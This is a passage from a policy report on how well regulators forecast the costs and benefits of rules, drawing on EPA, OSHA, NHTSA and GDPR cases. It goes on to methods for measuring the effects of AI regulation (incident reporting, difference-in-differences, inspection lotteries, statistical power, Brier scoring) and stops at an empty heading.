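Innovation explains much of the overestimate of cost per unit. In 1990 Congress limited sulphur dioxide from power stations and let their owners trade permits to emit it. Analysts expected scrubbers, which clean the exhaust gas, to remove 80–85% of the sulphur, but they removed about 95%. Analysts also assumed that old boilers could burn a mixture with only 5% low-sulphur coal, but operators found that they could burn one with 40%. Industry had forecast costs of up to $1,500 a ton, but by early 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about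 $150.

Officials once expected a limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Harrington and colleagues report that farmers took steps to avoid the problem and had to destroy three cows.

Rules that leave firms free to choose their method, for instance by letting them trade permits, tend to cost less than forecast. Agencies overestimated the costs of seven of the eight rules with market incentives in the 1999 sample. A firm that can profit from every extra ton of pollution it removes has a reason to look for cheaper ways to remove it.

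Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules to find out where forecasts go wrong. (Kopits and Wolverton work at the EPA and had conducted several of the studies.) For ten of the 13 rules, firms complied differently than the agency had expected. The EPA had used the wrong baseline for eight rules and given too little thought to new technology for six.

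One of those rules set emission standards for locomotives. The EPA expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives to the new standard within ten years, because they normally overhauled them every eight years. The railways rebuilt only 6%, apparently because they preferred to put off the expense and accept higher running costs. To meet a limit on arsenic in drinking water, many suppliers used an iron-based filter that the EPA had left out of its analysis because it was still in pilot tests.

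When firms protest and a government postpones a rule, the firms also gain years to find cheaper ways to comply. Their original estimate then looks like scaremongering, even if it was accurate for the original date. The same could happen with the AI Act. If the high-risk duties turn out to be cheap in 2029, the EU's postponement may be part of the reason, and the 2021 forecast could still have been right for 2025.

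The people who check a forecast influence which errors get corrected. If an agency's cost estimate is much too low, the affected industry will complain, and the agency will usually correct it. Few people have as strong a reason to complain about an estimate that is much too high. Agencies may even prefer a high figure, because a cautious estimate is easier to defend in court. The Commission similarly called its cost figures for the AI Act a theoretical maximum.

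Reason Foundation's *Examining the causes of cost overruns on rail and road projects* quotes research by Flyvbjerg and Bester on eight types of public investment. On average, forecasters did not overestimate the cost or underestimate the benefits of any type. A government and its contractor both want a bridge built, so neither gains from a pessimistic forecast or objects to a low cost estimate. The firms that have to pay for a regulation usually oppose it, which gives them a reason to challenge a low estimate.

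Agencies sometimes underestimate costs, especially when they count on a technology that doesn't exist yet. The EPA's 2010 renewable fuel standard assumed that companies would soon make large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste, but they made very little. In 2013, the price of the credits that refiners use to comply exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%, according to Morgenstern. Speculation probably raised the price, but the average price was also well above the forecast.

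### Why benefits come out too high

The formula for prevented harm multiplies a baseline by coverage, compliance and effectiveness, and agencies have made costly mistakes in several of these terms.

OSHA got the baseline wrong in a November 2000 rule on injuries from heavy lifting and repetitive movement. It predicted that these injuries would fall from 647,344 a year to 517,344 after ten years of compliance. Congress repealed the rule in March 2001, before it took effect, but injuries still fell to 435,180 by 2003. That was a drop of about 212,000, compared with the 130,000 OSHA had expected with the rule in place.

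The numbers show that OSHA failed to foresee how much employers would do on their own. OMB went further and called them "strongly suggestive" evidence that the rule would have been counterproductive, but the rule might still have prevented some of the remaining 435,180 injuries. OSHA also changed how employers record injuries in 2002, so part of the fall may reflect the new recording method rather than fewer injuries.

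The steel industry spent far less than forecast on OSHA's 1970s coke oven rule, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. According to OMB, the engineering the rule relied on also turned out not to be feasible, so the true cost of meeting the standard was higher than OSHA had thought. In lead smelters, employers handed out respirators instead of installing the expected equipment. The respirators gave workers some protection, but the air in the plants still contained extremely high levels of lead several years later.

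In other cases people complied, but the measure itself was weak. The EPA required some areas to test cars' exhaust more thoroughly and have the dirty ones repaired. It slightly underestimated the cost of the repairs but greatly overestimated how much pollution they would prevent.

Like many AI rules, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) egg rule aimed to make a product safer by changing how producers work. It required farmers to take measures against a type of salmonella that occurs almost only in eggs. The economist Randall Lutter compared illness from this type with illness from other types, which are common in poultry meat and are affected by the same general risks, such as poor hygiene. If the rule worked, cases of the egg type should have fallen relative to the others after the FDA introduced it. Lutter detected no effect. The rule may still have had a modest effect that was hidden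 by normal variation in food poisoning cases, but the FDA had expected a clear effect.

Forecasts for workplace safety rules have the worst record. OMB had results on benefits for 12 OSHA rules, and OSHA had overestimated the benefits of 11. For three rules from the 1990s, on logging, scaffolding and electricity generation, later researchers found no benefit. OMB rates NHTSA as the most accurate agency, but even NHTSA overestimated the benefits of five rules out of eight. It is the only agency in the sample that underestimated the benefits of any rule, which it did for side-impact protection in light trucks and reflective tape on heavy trucks.

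### Which rules get studied

None of these counts comes from a random sample of rules. Half of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed are about two programmes for power stations, because federal agencies collect detailed data on every boiler. Economists also like to study markets, so rules with tradable permits and similar incentives made up almost a third of the 1999 sample, though they are a tiny share of American regulation. Those rules tend to cost less than forecast, so the sample probably exaggerates how often cost forecasts are too high.

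Morgenstern's project tried to avoid this by evaluating whole classes of rules, such as every standard for toxic air pollution from industry. Missing data made that impossible, so the institute invited proposals and picked the best ones. Researchers tend to propose rules they can measure, so rules with vague aims and no data, including several AI rules, would not have been in any of these samples. It is unknown whether such rules do better or worse than the rules that were studied.

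The "results" are also estimates, because they depend on an estimated baseline. Five of the case studies in the 2021 review are by EPA economists, who published them in 2014 as a systematic check on the agency's own forecasts. Even with access to the EPA's files, the economists struggled to get data, and their study of locomotives relied mainly on one industry expert. Few of the 28 studies produced a figure for a rule's total cost.

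### The third brake light

The most instructive safety forecast is the one for the third brake light, which every new car sold in the United States has had since the 1986 model year. It sits in the middle, higher than the other two, so that drivers behind notice sooner that the car is slowing down. NHTSA had better evidence for requiring this light than any government has for an AI rule. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, researchers fitted it to some of the cars in several taxi and company fleets and left the others unchanged. The cars with the light were hit from behind while braking about half as often.

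To turn this into a forecast, NHTSA had to allow for rear-end crashes in which the front car isn't braking, such as when it is already stopped at a red light. About two thirds of rear-end crashes involve braking, so halving those would prevent roughly a third of all rear-end crashes.

Once millions of cars had the lamp, NHTSA tested the forecast with police reports. It compared cars built just before the requirement with cars built just after it. It measured how often each group was hit from behind relative to its other crashes, to account for differences in how much and where people drove. In 1987 the lamp reduced rear-end crashes by 8.5%. The effect then shrank, and from 1989 to 1995 it was steady at 4.3%, with a margin of error from 2.9% to 5.8%. OMB therefore lists the benefits as overestimated by a factor of eight. The lamp also cost about twice as much as NHTSA had expected.

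Novelty probably explains much of the decline. In the trials, a car with a third light was rare and caught the attention of the driver behind. By the mid-1990s most cars had one, and drivers had got used to it. But only the drop from 8.5% to 4.3% can be confidently attributed to habit, because the much larger drop, from a third to 8.5%, had already happened by 1987, when most cars still lacked the light.

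That larger drop must have other causes, some of which may lie in how the trials were run. Taxis spend their days braking in dense traffic, where an extra brake light is most useful. Fleet managers also log small bumps that never reach a police report, and the lamp may prevent more of those than of serious crashes. The trials were sound experiments, but they could not have revealed either problem. The error came from applying their result to different cars, different roads and a different way of counting crashes.

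The rule was still a success. NHTSA estimates that the lamps cost about $206 million a year and prevent about $655 million in vehicle damage, not counting the injuries they prevent. The forecast was eight times too high, but this did no harm because the lamp was so cheap. For a costlier device with forecast benefits of three times its cost, the same error would have led NHTSA to require something that cost more than it was worth.

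### The GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the closest thing to a precedent for the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in January 2012, and it took effect in May 2018. Like the AI Act, it applies to nearly every industry, protects fundamental rights, relies heavily on documentation, and allows fines based on worldwide turnover.

The Commission's best-known forecast about the GDPR was that it would save businesses money. Each member state previously had its own data protection law, based on a 1995 EU directive, and a company active in several countries had to comply with each version. The Commission estimated that these differences cost businesses nearly €3 billion a year in paperwork and that a single law would save them about €2.3 billion a year. The British government's 2012 assessment instead estimated a net cost of £100–360 million a year for the UK alone. It gave more weight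 to the new duties, while the Commission had concentrated on the paperwork that would disappear.

Like many EU forecasts, the €2.3 billion estimate was also based on a draft of the law. During four years of negotiation, the member states obtained dozens of clauses that let them set some of their own rules, such as the age at which children can consent to online services. Each clause took away a little of the uniformity that was supposed to produce the saving.

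As a forecast, it names an outcome (administrative cost), and it has a baseline and a size. It gives no range, no year by which the saving should appear, and no way to measure it. Perhaps for that reason, nobody seems to have tested it directly. Economists have instead measured effects that the Commission did not forecast:

- **Investment.** Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared venture capital deals for technology firms in the EU and the United States. In the months after the GDPR took effect, the number of deals in the EU fell by roughly a quarter relative to the American number.
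- **Apps.** Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half.
- **Tracking.** Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, by 15% just after the deadline. The market became more concentrated, because sites tended to drop the smaller suppliers. By the end of 2018 the number of suppliers was back to its earlier level.
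- **Data use.** Demirer and colleagues (2024) compared European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing. The researchers calculate that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

These studies vary in strength. Comparing Europe with America is reasonable for investment and data use, though other differences between the two economies may have contributed to the results. The app study has a weaker baseline, because developers worldwide sell to Europeans and no group of apps was clearly unaffected. Its result depends on timing, so other app store changes in the same months could distort it.

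None of them tests the €2.3 billion forecast, since a company can save on paperwork in 27 countries and still find data more expensive to use. But together they make it hard to believe that the law lowered the overall cost of doing business, even though many politicians presented it that way.

Economic studies of the GDPR also leave out most of what the law was for. Storing less data is a disadvantage for a firm that wants to analyse it, but it may benefit customers, because criminals can't steal data the firm no longer has. An app that disappeared may have been a harmless game or a device for harvesting contacts. Economists could count deals, apps and gigabytes, but no register records how many people avoided fraud, embarrassment or unfair treatment because an organisation handled their data more carefully. Reported data breaches are no substitute, because the GDPR made reporting compulsory.

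The Commission has evaluated the law twice, in 2020 and 2024, as the GDPR requires, and was more candid in both reports than in its forecast. In 2020 it concluded that the law had met most of its objectives, but admitted that national differences still caused trouble for companies working across borders and that small firms found compliance difficult. The €2.3 billion forecast depended on removing those differences. The Commission acted on some of what it found, for example by proposing a law in 2023 to speed up cases that involve several countries.

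However, the Commission mostly measured awareness and enforcement activity. In 2020 it cited a survey in which 69% of people in the EU had heard of the GDPR. In 2024 it reported that authorities had issued more than 6,600 fines worth about €4.2 billion. Fines show that authorities were enforcing the law and that companies had broken it, but they don't measure how many violations the law has prevented. The Commission did not follow up the €2.3 billion estimate with a figure for what companies had actually saved.

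### What carries over to AI

Most AI rules have no benefit forecast, so officials can't yet make the most common error in the older record, which is overestimating benefits. That error will matter as soon as they start to give numbers, particularly for rules about how companies manage risk. In 1992 OSHA began to enforce its process safety management rule, which requires chemical plants to analyse their hazards, write down operating procedures, train staff and audit themselves. These duties are much more like the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems than a brake light requirement is. According to the research OMB collected, OSHA had overestimated the rule's benefits by a factor of ten.

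One evaluation of one rule is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be careful with the effectiveness figure in a forecast for AI audits or documentation. In the invented example of independent testing, the rule had to prevent 31% of the 960 incidents it reached to break even. If officials assumed 40%, they would forecast 384 prevented incidents and adopt the rule. If the true rate were a tenth of that, the rule would prevent about 38 incidents and fall well short of breaking even.

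The AI Act's duty to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a machine is a direct parallel to the brake light. If an experiment shows volunteers one labelled video among ten unlabelled ones, the label may make them much more suspicious. But once most online content carries a label, people may stop noticing it, much as they click through the consent banners that became common under the GDPR. A trial lasting several months, in which nearly everything carries a label, would give a better estimate of the lasting effect than a short experiment.

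Some of the reasons that costs fell in other industries also apply to AI, perhaps more strongly. Software firms can change their methods faster than a power company can replace a boiler, and the AI Act mostly lets them choose how to comply. The renewable fuel standard shows the opposite risk. If a rule depends on a technique that doesn't work reliably yet, such as a watermark that survives editing, an official who assumes it will soon be ready may badly underestimate the cost.

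AI differs most from these fields in how quickly the baseline changes. The EPA got the baseline wrong for eight of 13 rules in industries such as paper, railways and electricity, whose products change slowly and whose equipment lasts for decades. Within 20 months of the Commission's 2021 assessment, the release of ChatGPT had changed the market its experts described.

Evaluators will have the same difficulty after an AI rule takes effect. Lutter could compare two kinds of salmonella because the egg rule affected only one of them, and NHTSA could compare cars from consecutive model years because little else about them had changed. Successive AI models differ in almost everything, and a developer that sells in Europe often changes its product for the whole world, which leaves no unaffected version to compare.

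Officials also have too few comparable rules to work out how far forecasts about software regulation usually miss and adjust new ones accordingly. None of OMB's 47 rules is about software, and the GDPR is a single case in which nobody measured the main benefit. The older record offers only a rough starting point. Agencies overestimated benefits in about two thirds of the cases where an error was possible, often by a factor of two or more. That is a good reason to include a very small effect in the range, but officials can't use it to decide how far to lower the estimate for an audit of a hiring system.

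## How to measure what an AI rule changed

To find out what an AI rule changed, an evaluator needs to count the harm the same way before and after the rule, and estimate how much harm would have occurred without it. The AI Act provides for some of this counting but almost none of the estimation.

### What the AI Act's incident reports will count

The AI Act's main reporting duty is in Article 73. According to the current text on the European Commission's web page *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths and serious injuries, major disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The provider has 15 days from learning of an incident, ten if someone died, and two for disrupted infrastructure or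 an infringement that harms people in several countries. National authorities tell the Commission about every serious incident, so it could count them across the EU.

The incident reports won't include the number of systems in use because Article 73 doesn't require providers to give it. In 2021 the Commission planned to track incidents as a share of that number. Suppose providers report 300 incidents in one year and 400 in the next. If the number of systems doubled from 10,000 to 20,000, the rate fell from three incidents per 100 systems to two, so the average system became safer. If the number stayed at 10,000, the rate rose to four. The EU database of registered systems will help a little, but a system that ranks emergency patients in one hospital and a hiring tool that screens a million applicants each have one entry.

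Some injuries will be missing too. The AI Act requires makers of medical devices, and providers of listed systems that already report under an equivalent EU law, to report only violations of fundamental rights. An evaluator would need to add the injuries from other registers, which may define them differently.

The AI Omnibus made it harder to compare incident reports across countries. Providers now report some incidents to the Commission's AI Office, mainly those involving systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model. The AI Office passes the information to the country where the provider or its representative is based, so Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, could receive reports about harm in Spain.

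None of this matters much for the European Commission's aims for the reports. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists those aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, acting quickly and building public trust. One report about a dangerous system is enough to start a recall, but measuring the Act's effect takes a consistent count over several years.

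### Incident reports on the largest models

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, gives a five-day deadline for serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers may group similar incidents, and they send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem. The firm suggests that the template has no clear field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final. A count of reports could therefore include one long incident five times and ten similar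 incidents only once.

In California, SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year, and New York's RAISE Act will add its own reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, had recommended such reporting, partly because existing regulators could act on the risks it uncovers.

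These laws cover only a few developers, so counting the models is easy. But the events are so rare that the yearly count may well be zero with or without the law.

Unlike these reports, public collections such as the AI Incident Database include incidents from before the laws existed. But their totals depend on how much journalists write about AI. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardised and independently verified system for tracking AI's harms, which would avoid relying on journalists or the companies.

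### Why recorded incidents can rise while harm falls

A new reporting duty changes how many incidents companies report as well as how many occur. In this invented example, the rule works, but the official figures suggest the opposite:

| | Year before the rule | Year after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share that companies reported | 20% | 50% |
| Incidents on record | 200 | 400 |

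Harm fell by a fifth while recorded incidents doubled. Harm can also rise while recorded incidents fall, if companies become more reluctant to report for fear of fines.

An evaluator can estimate the share of incidents that companies report by comparing their reports with a second source, such as insurance claims. Suppose that in the second year the insurers know of 200 incidents, and 100 of those are also among the 400 official reports. In that case, companies reported half of the incidents the insurers know of. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 800 (400 ÷ 0.5). Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and checking how many of the next catch have marks. The estimate will be too low if some incidents, such as the most serious ones, are more likely to reach both lists.

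The evaluator also needs data from the second source for the year before the rule, and a government can't collect it later. For the high-risk rules, this is easiest to arrange before December 2027.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's experience shows how little an evaluator can learn if nobody knows which systems a rule covers. The city's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

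The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8 (24 ÷ 30). In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular result.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had published an audit.

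That figure doesn't show that the other 95% broke the law. Broadly, the law applies only if the tool's output counts for more than any other factor or overrules a human's judgment, so two companies can use the same software and have different duties. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets that test. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may believe the law doesn't apply, or may be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

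The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because they can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. They conclude that nobody can know whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

Gerchick et al. (2025) later collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 bias audits. The earlier search found 18 reports in 2023, but it covered only a sample of employers, so the increase doesn't measure compliance either.

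The city's enforcement figures are just as hard to interpret. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department that enforces the law.

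The department has agreed to fix how it handles complaints. If three quarters of real complaints also failed to reach it, the fix alone would quadruple the number that arrive, even if employers discriminated as much as before.

The city's list of its own AI tools has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to say which tools they use. A spokesperson replied that the city's March 2026 report listed a record number of tools. Agencies may have acquired more tools, or may only have reported more of the ones they already had.

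The city could have measured discrimination without help from employers. Economists do this by sending fictional job applications that differ in the applicant's name. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 applications to 108 companies and found that employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often. The city could have run such a test before July 2023 and again a year later. If employers respond to about a quarter of applications, the city would have needed roughly 200,000 applications over the two rounds to reliably detect that the law had halved a gap of that size.

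### When the Commission will review the AI Act

The AI Act obliges the Commission to evaluate the law at fixed dates, which the European Commission's *Article 112* gives:

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Possible changes to high-risk areas, transparency duties and supervision |
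| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, including how enforcement is organised |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement in the first years |

The AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the due dates for these reports. The 2028 report is therefore due on the day the rules for products start, and eight months after the rules for listed uses start. Even the 2029 report will have at most 20 months of data on listed uses and 12 months on products, and in practice it will have less because officials need time to write it.

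For the 2028 report, the Commission must pay specific attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines they impose, the technical standards available and the number of companies entering the market. These topics help in managing the law, but none of them measures harm. When it proposes amendments, the Commission must also consider AI's effects on health, safety and fundamental rights. Those effects are different from the effects of the Act itself, because AI could become more harmful even if the Act prevents a lot of harm.

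### Before-and-after studies

The simplest way to measure a rule's effect is to compare the years before and after it, but this can mislead if the outcome was already changing. Suppose a country recorded 120, 110 and 100 serious injuries from AI-guided machines in the three years before a rule, and 80 in the year after. Injuries were already falling by ten a year, so there would probably have been 90 without the rule, which puts its effect at ten fewer injuries. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the effect at 20 because it ignores the earlier decline.

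Comparing what happened after a rule with the trend before it requires several years of earlier data and a trend steady enough to extend. AI-guided machinery might qualify, since accident registers already exist. Language models don't, because their number of users is growing too fast for anyone to project a trend with confidence. The chip export controls also lacked enough earlier data.

An evaluator also has to check that nothing else changed at the same time. If employers bought newer, safer machines in the year the rule took effect, the calculation would include the machines' benefit in the rule's effect.

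### Comparing places with and without a rule

Comparing a place that has a rule with one that doesn't can help separate the rule's effect from other changes. Suppose one state adopts a rule on AI in factories and its neighbour does not. Injuries fall from 100 to 80 in the first state and from 90 to 82 in the second. Subtracting the neighbour's decline of 8 from the first state's decline of 20 gives an estimated effect of 12 fewer injuries. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that injuries in both states would have changed by the same amount without the rule, and an evaluator can test this by checking whether they changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

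The method becomes more complicated when places adopt a rule at different times, as US states do. Suppose State A's rule prevents two injuries in its first year and six in its second, as factories learn to comply. State B adopts the same rule a year later and prevents two injuries in its first year, while injuries in A fall by another four. An evaluator who compares B with A would conclude that the rule raised injuries in B by two. The evaluator can avoid this error by comparing B only with states that have not yet adopted the rule.

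Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 allowed an unusually clean comparison because other European countries kept access. Italy's data protection authority acted against OpenAI on 31 March, and people in Italy could not officially use ChatGPT until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around blocked websites, which may explain part of the recovery.

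The same economists later studied more than 36,000 programmers for *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). This time they found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Their results therefore depend on which programmers they include and how they measure output, even though the ban was sudden and affected only one country. Neither paper measures whether the ban protected privacy, which was its purpose.

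### Models sold worldwide

A comparison between places fails if the rule also changes what happens in the place without it. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to a model because of a Californian law and sells the same model everywhere. Incidents fall from 50 to 40 in both California and Texas. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of zero, although the law prevented ten incidents in each state. This problem affects SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, since all three regulate how developers build and manage models.

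Rules on how local organisations use AI are easier to study. *Null Compliance* describes an employer that said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. An evaluator could compare the people this company hires in New York with those it hires elsewhere, but this would measure the effect of giving up the tool rather than auditing it.

The AI Act's high-risk rules start on the same day in all 27 member states, so no member state can serve as an unregulated comparison. An evaluator could instead compare countries with strict and weak enforcement, but countries that prepare early probably differ in other ways too.

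The Act's exemption for older systems might provide a better comparison. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council clarified that systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.) An evaluator could compare systems released shortly before and after December 2027, much as NHTSA compared cars built before and after the brake light requirement.

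Developers know the date in advance, though, and those with the most to hide may hurry to release their systems before it. The older systems would then be worse from the start, and the rules would look more effective than they are. Providers of exempt systems also don't have to report incidents under Article 73, so the evaluator would need data on both groups from hospitals, employers and other users.

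### Choosing whom to inspect by lottery

A regulator can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which firms to inspect. It lists all the firms a rule covers, inspects a randomly chosen half, and collects the same outcome data from both halves. Random selection should make the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured.

California has assigned workplace safety inspections in dangerous industries by lottery. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not drawn. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26% relative to the comparison group.

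An experiment in Gujarat, India, is even closer to AI auditing. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on a random group of factories. In that group, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Auditors chosen by the factories often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. Employers in New York City choose and pay their own bias auditors, so the city could run the same experiment.

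Lotteries suit rules that cover many more firms than the regulator can inspect, such as the AI Act's duties for systems used in hiring or lending. The regulator can still inspect firms after urgent complaints and leave those firms out of the study. If hundreds of employers rent the same hiring software, the regulator should draw lots among the software suppliers instead, because a supplier that fixes a fault for one inspected employer will probably fix it for all of them. Lotteries don't suit rules such as SB 53, which cover so few developers that comparing five with five others would show very little.

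An inspection lottery measures how much inspections add to a rule's effect. It can't measure the rule's whole effect, because firms that aren't drawn also have to comply and may do so for fear of being drawn next.

### Rare events

Even a good comparison fails if there are too few events. Suppose a type of serious incident happens ten times a year on average, and a rule reduces that average to seven. Without the rule, the yearly count would vary by chance between about four and 16, so a count of seven in the first year after the rule would not show that it had any effect.

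An evaluator can calculate how many years of data they need. If incidents are independent, the variance of a count equals its average. The expected totals are 10*n* incidents over the *n* years before the rule and 7*n* over the *n* years after it. The expected difference is 3*n*, and the standard deviation of the difference (its typical random error) is √(17*n*).

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% power. To achieve both, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations:

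3*n* = 2.8 × √(17*n*), so *n* = 2.8² × 17 ÷ 9 ≈ 15

The evaluator needs 15 years of data before the rule and 15 years after it. With only three years on each side, the chance of detecting the effect is about one in four, so a study that found no significant change would be weak evidence that the rule failed.

| Incidents per year without the rule | With the rule | Years of data needed on each side |
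|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 148 |
| 10 | 9 | 149 |
| 10 | 7 | 15 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 90 | 15 |
| 100 | 70 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1.5 |

These figures also assume that nothing else changes over 30 years, which is unrealistic for AI. Adding a comparison place of the same size would help, but it would more than double the time needed, to about 32 years on each side of the rule, because the other place's counts also vary by chance.

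The best remedy is to count more events. One country with ten incidents a year can't evaluate its rule, but ten such countries, with 100 incidents a year between them, could detect the same 30% reduction in about a year and a half. They would have to define incidents the same way, as the AI Act should make EU countries do. Evaluators can also count less serious incidents if they have the same causes as the serious ones. A factory robot that stops too late will bruise many workers for every one it injures badly, so bruises are worth counting. A chatbot's small errors, however, may be a poor measure of the risk that it will help someone make a weapon.

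### Earlier indicators

If harm takes years to count, evaluators can use indicators that change sooner. For example, if a model fails 4% of the tasks in a safety test and a newer version fails 2%, about 1,140 tasks per version are enough to detect the difference with the same 5% risk and 80% power. A developer could run them in a day. Regulators could also count how many of the faults auditors find are fixed within six months.

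These indicators are useful only if they change along with the harm. The impact ratio is an obvious indicator in New York City's published audits, and it makes the audited hiring tools look very good. *Null Compliance* collected 386 of these ratios, and only nine were below 0.8.

But auditors in a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The published reports also left out 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of those were for Indigenous people. A rise in the average published ratio next year could mean that employers had adopted fairer tools, or that more employers with bad results had chosen not to publish them.

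Test results have a similar weakness. A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble the test, which lowers the failure rate without changing how the model behaves for ordinary users. Repair counts can also mislead, since an auditor who wants to look productive can report many trivial faults that are easy to fix.

Regulators can reduce these problems by choosing the tests themselves, keeping some tasks secret and publishing every result. They can also check whether an indicator predicts harm before they rely on it. A labour inspectorate could test how quickly 500 factory robots stop when a person steps in front of them, then follow the injury records of their workplaces for three years. If the robots that stopped fastest caused no fewer injuries than the others, a rule that made robots stop faster would probably not prevent many.

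## How forecasts about AI policy could be recorded and scored

Once evaluators have measured a rule's effects, they can check how well officials predicted them, provided the officials recorded their predictions beforehand. Forecasters have good methods for scoring predictions of events such as elections, but predictions of a rule's effects are harder to score because nobody observes those effects directly.

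### Scoring a probability

The most common score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, so lower scores are better. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a country will record more than 100 injuries from AI-guided machines next year. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

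The table shows what a forecaster who really believes in a 70% chance can expect from different answers.

| Answer | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

When a score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening does best on average by saying 70%. If the score were the plain difference, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%. Lower scores are better, so it would be better to exaggerate. Statisticians call a score that rewards honesty "proper".

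A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But if 5% of AI laws are repealed within a year, someone who answers 5% for every law is perfectly calibrated without showing which laws are more likely to be repealed. The Brier score rewards both calibration and distinguishing those laws from the rest.

The score works poorly for rare events. If the true chance of an event is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% beats one who says 3% by an average of only 0.0004 per question. Telling the two apart reliably would take several hundred such questions, and there will not be that many about AI catastrophes.

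### Scoring a predicted effect

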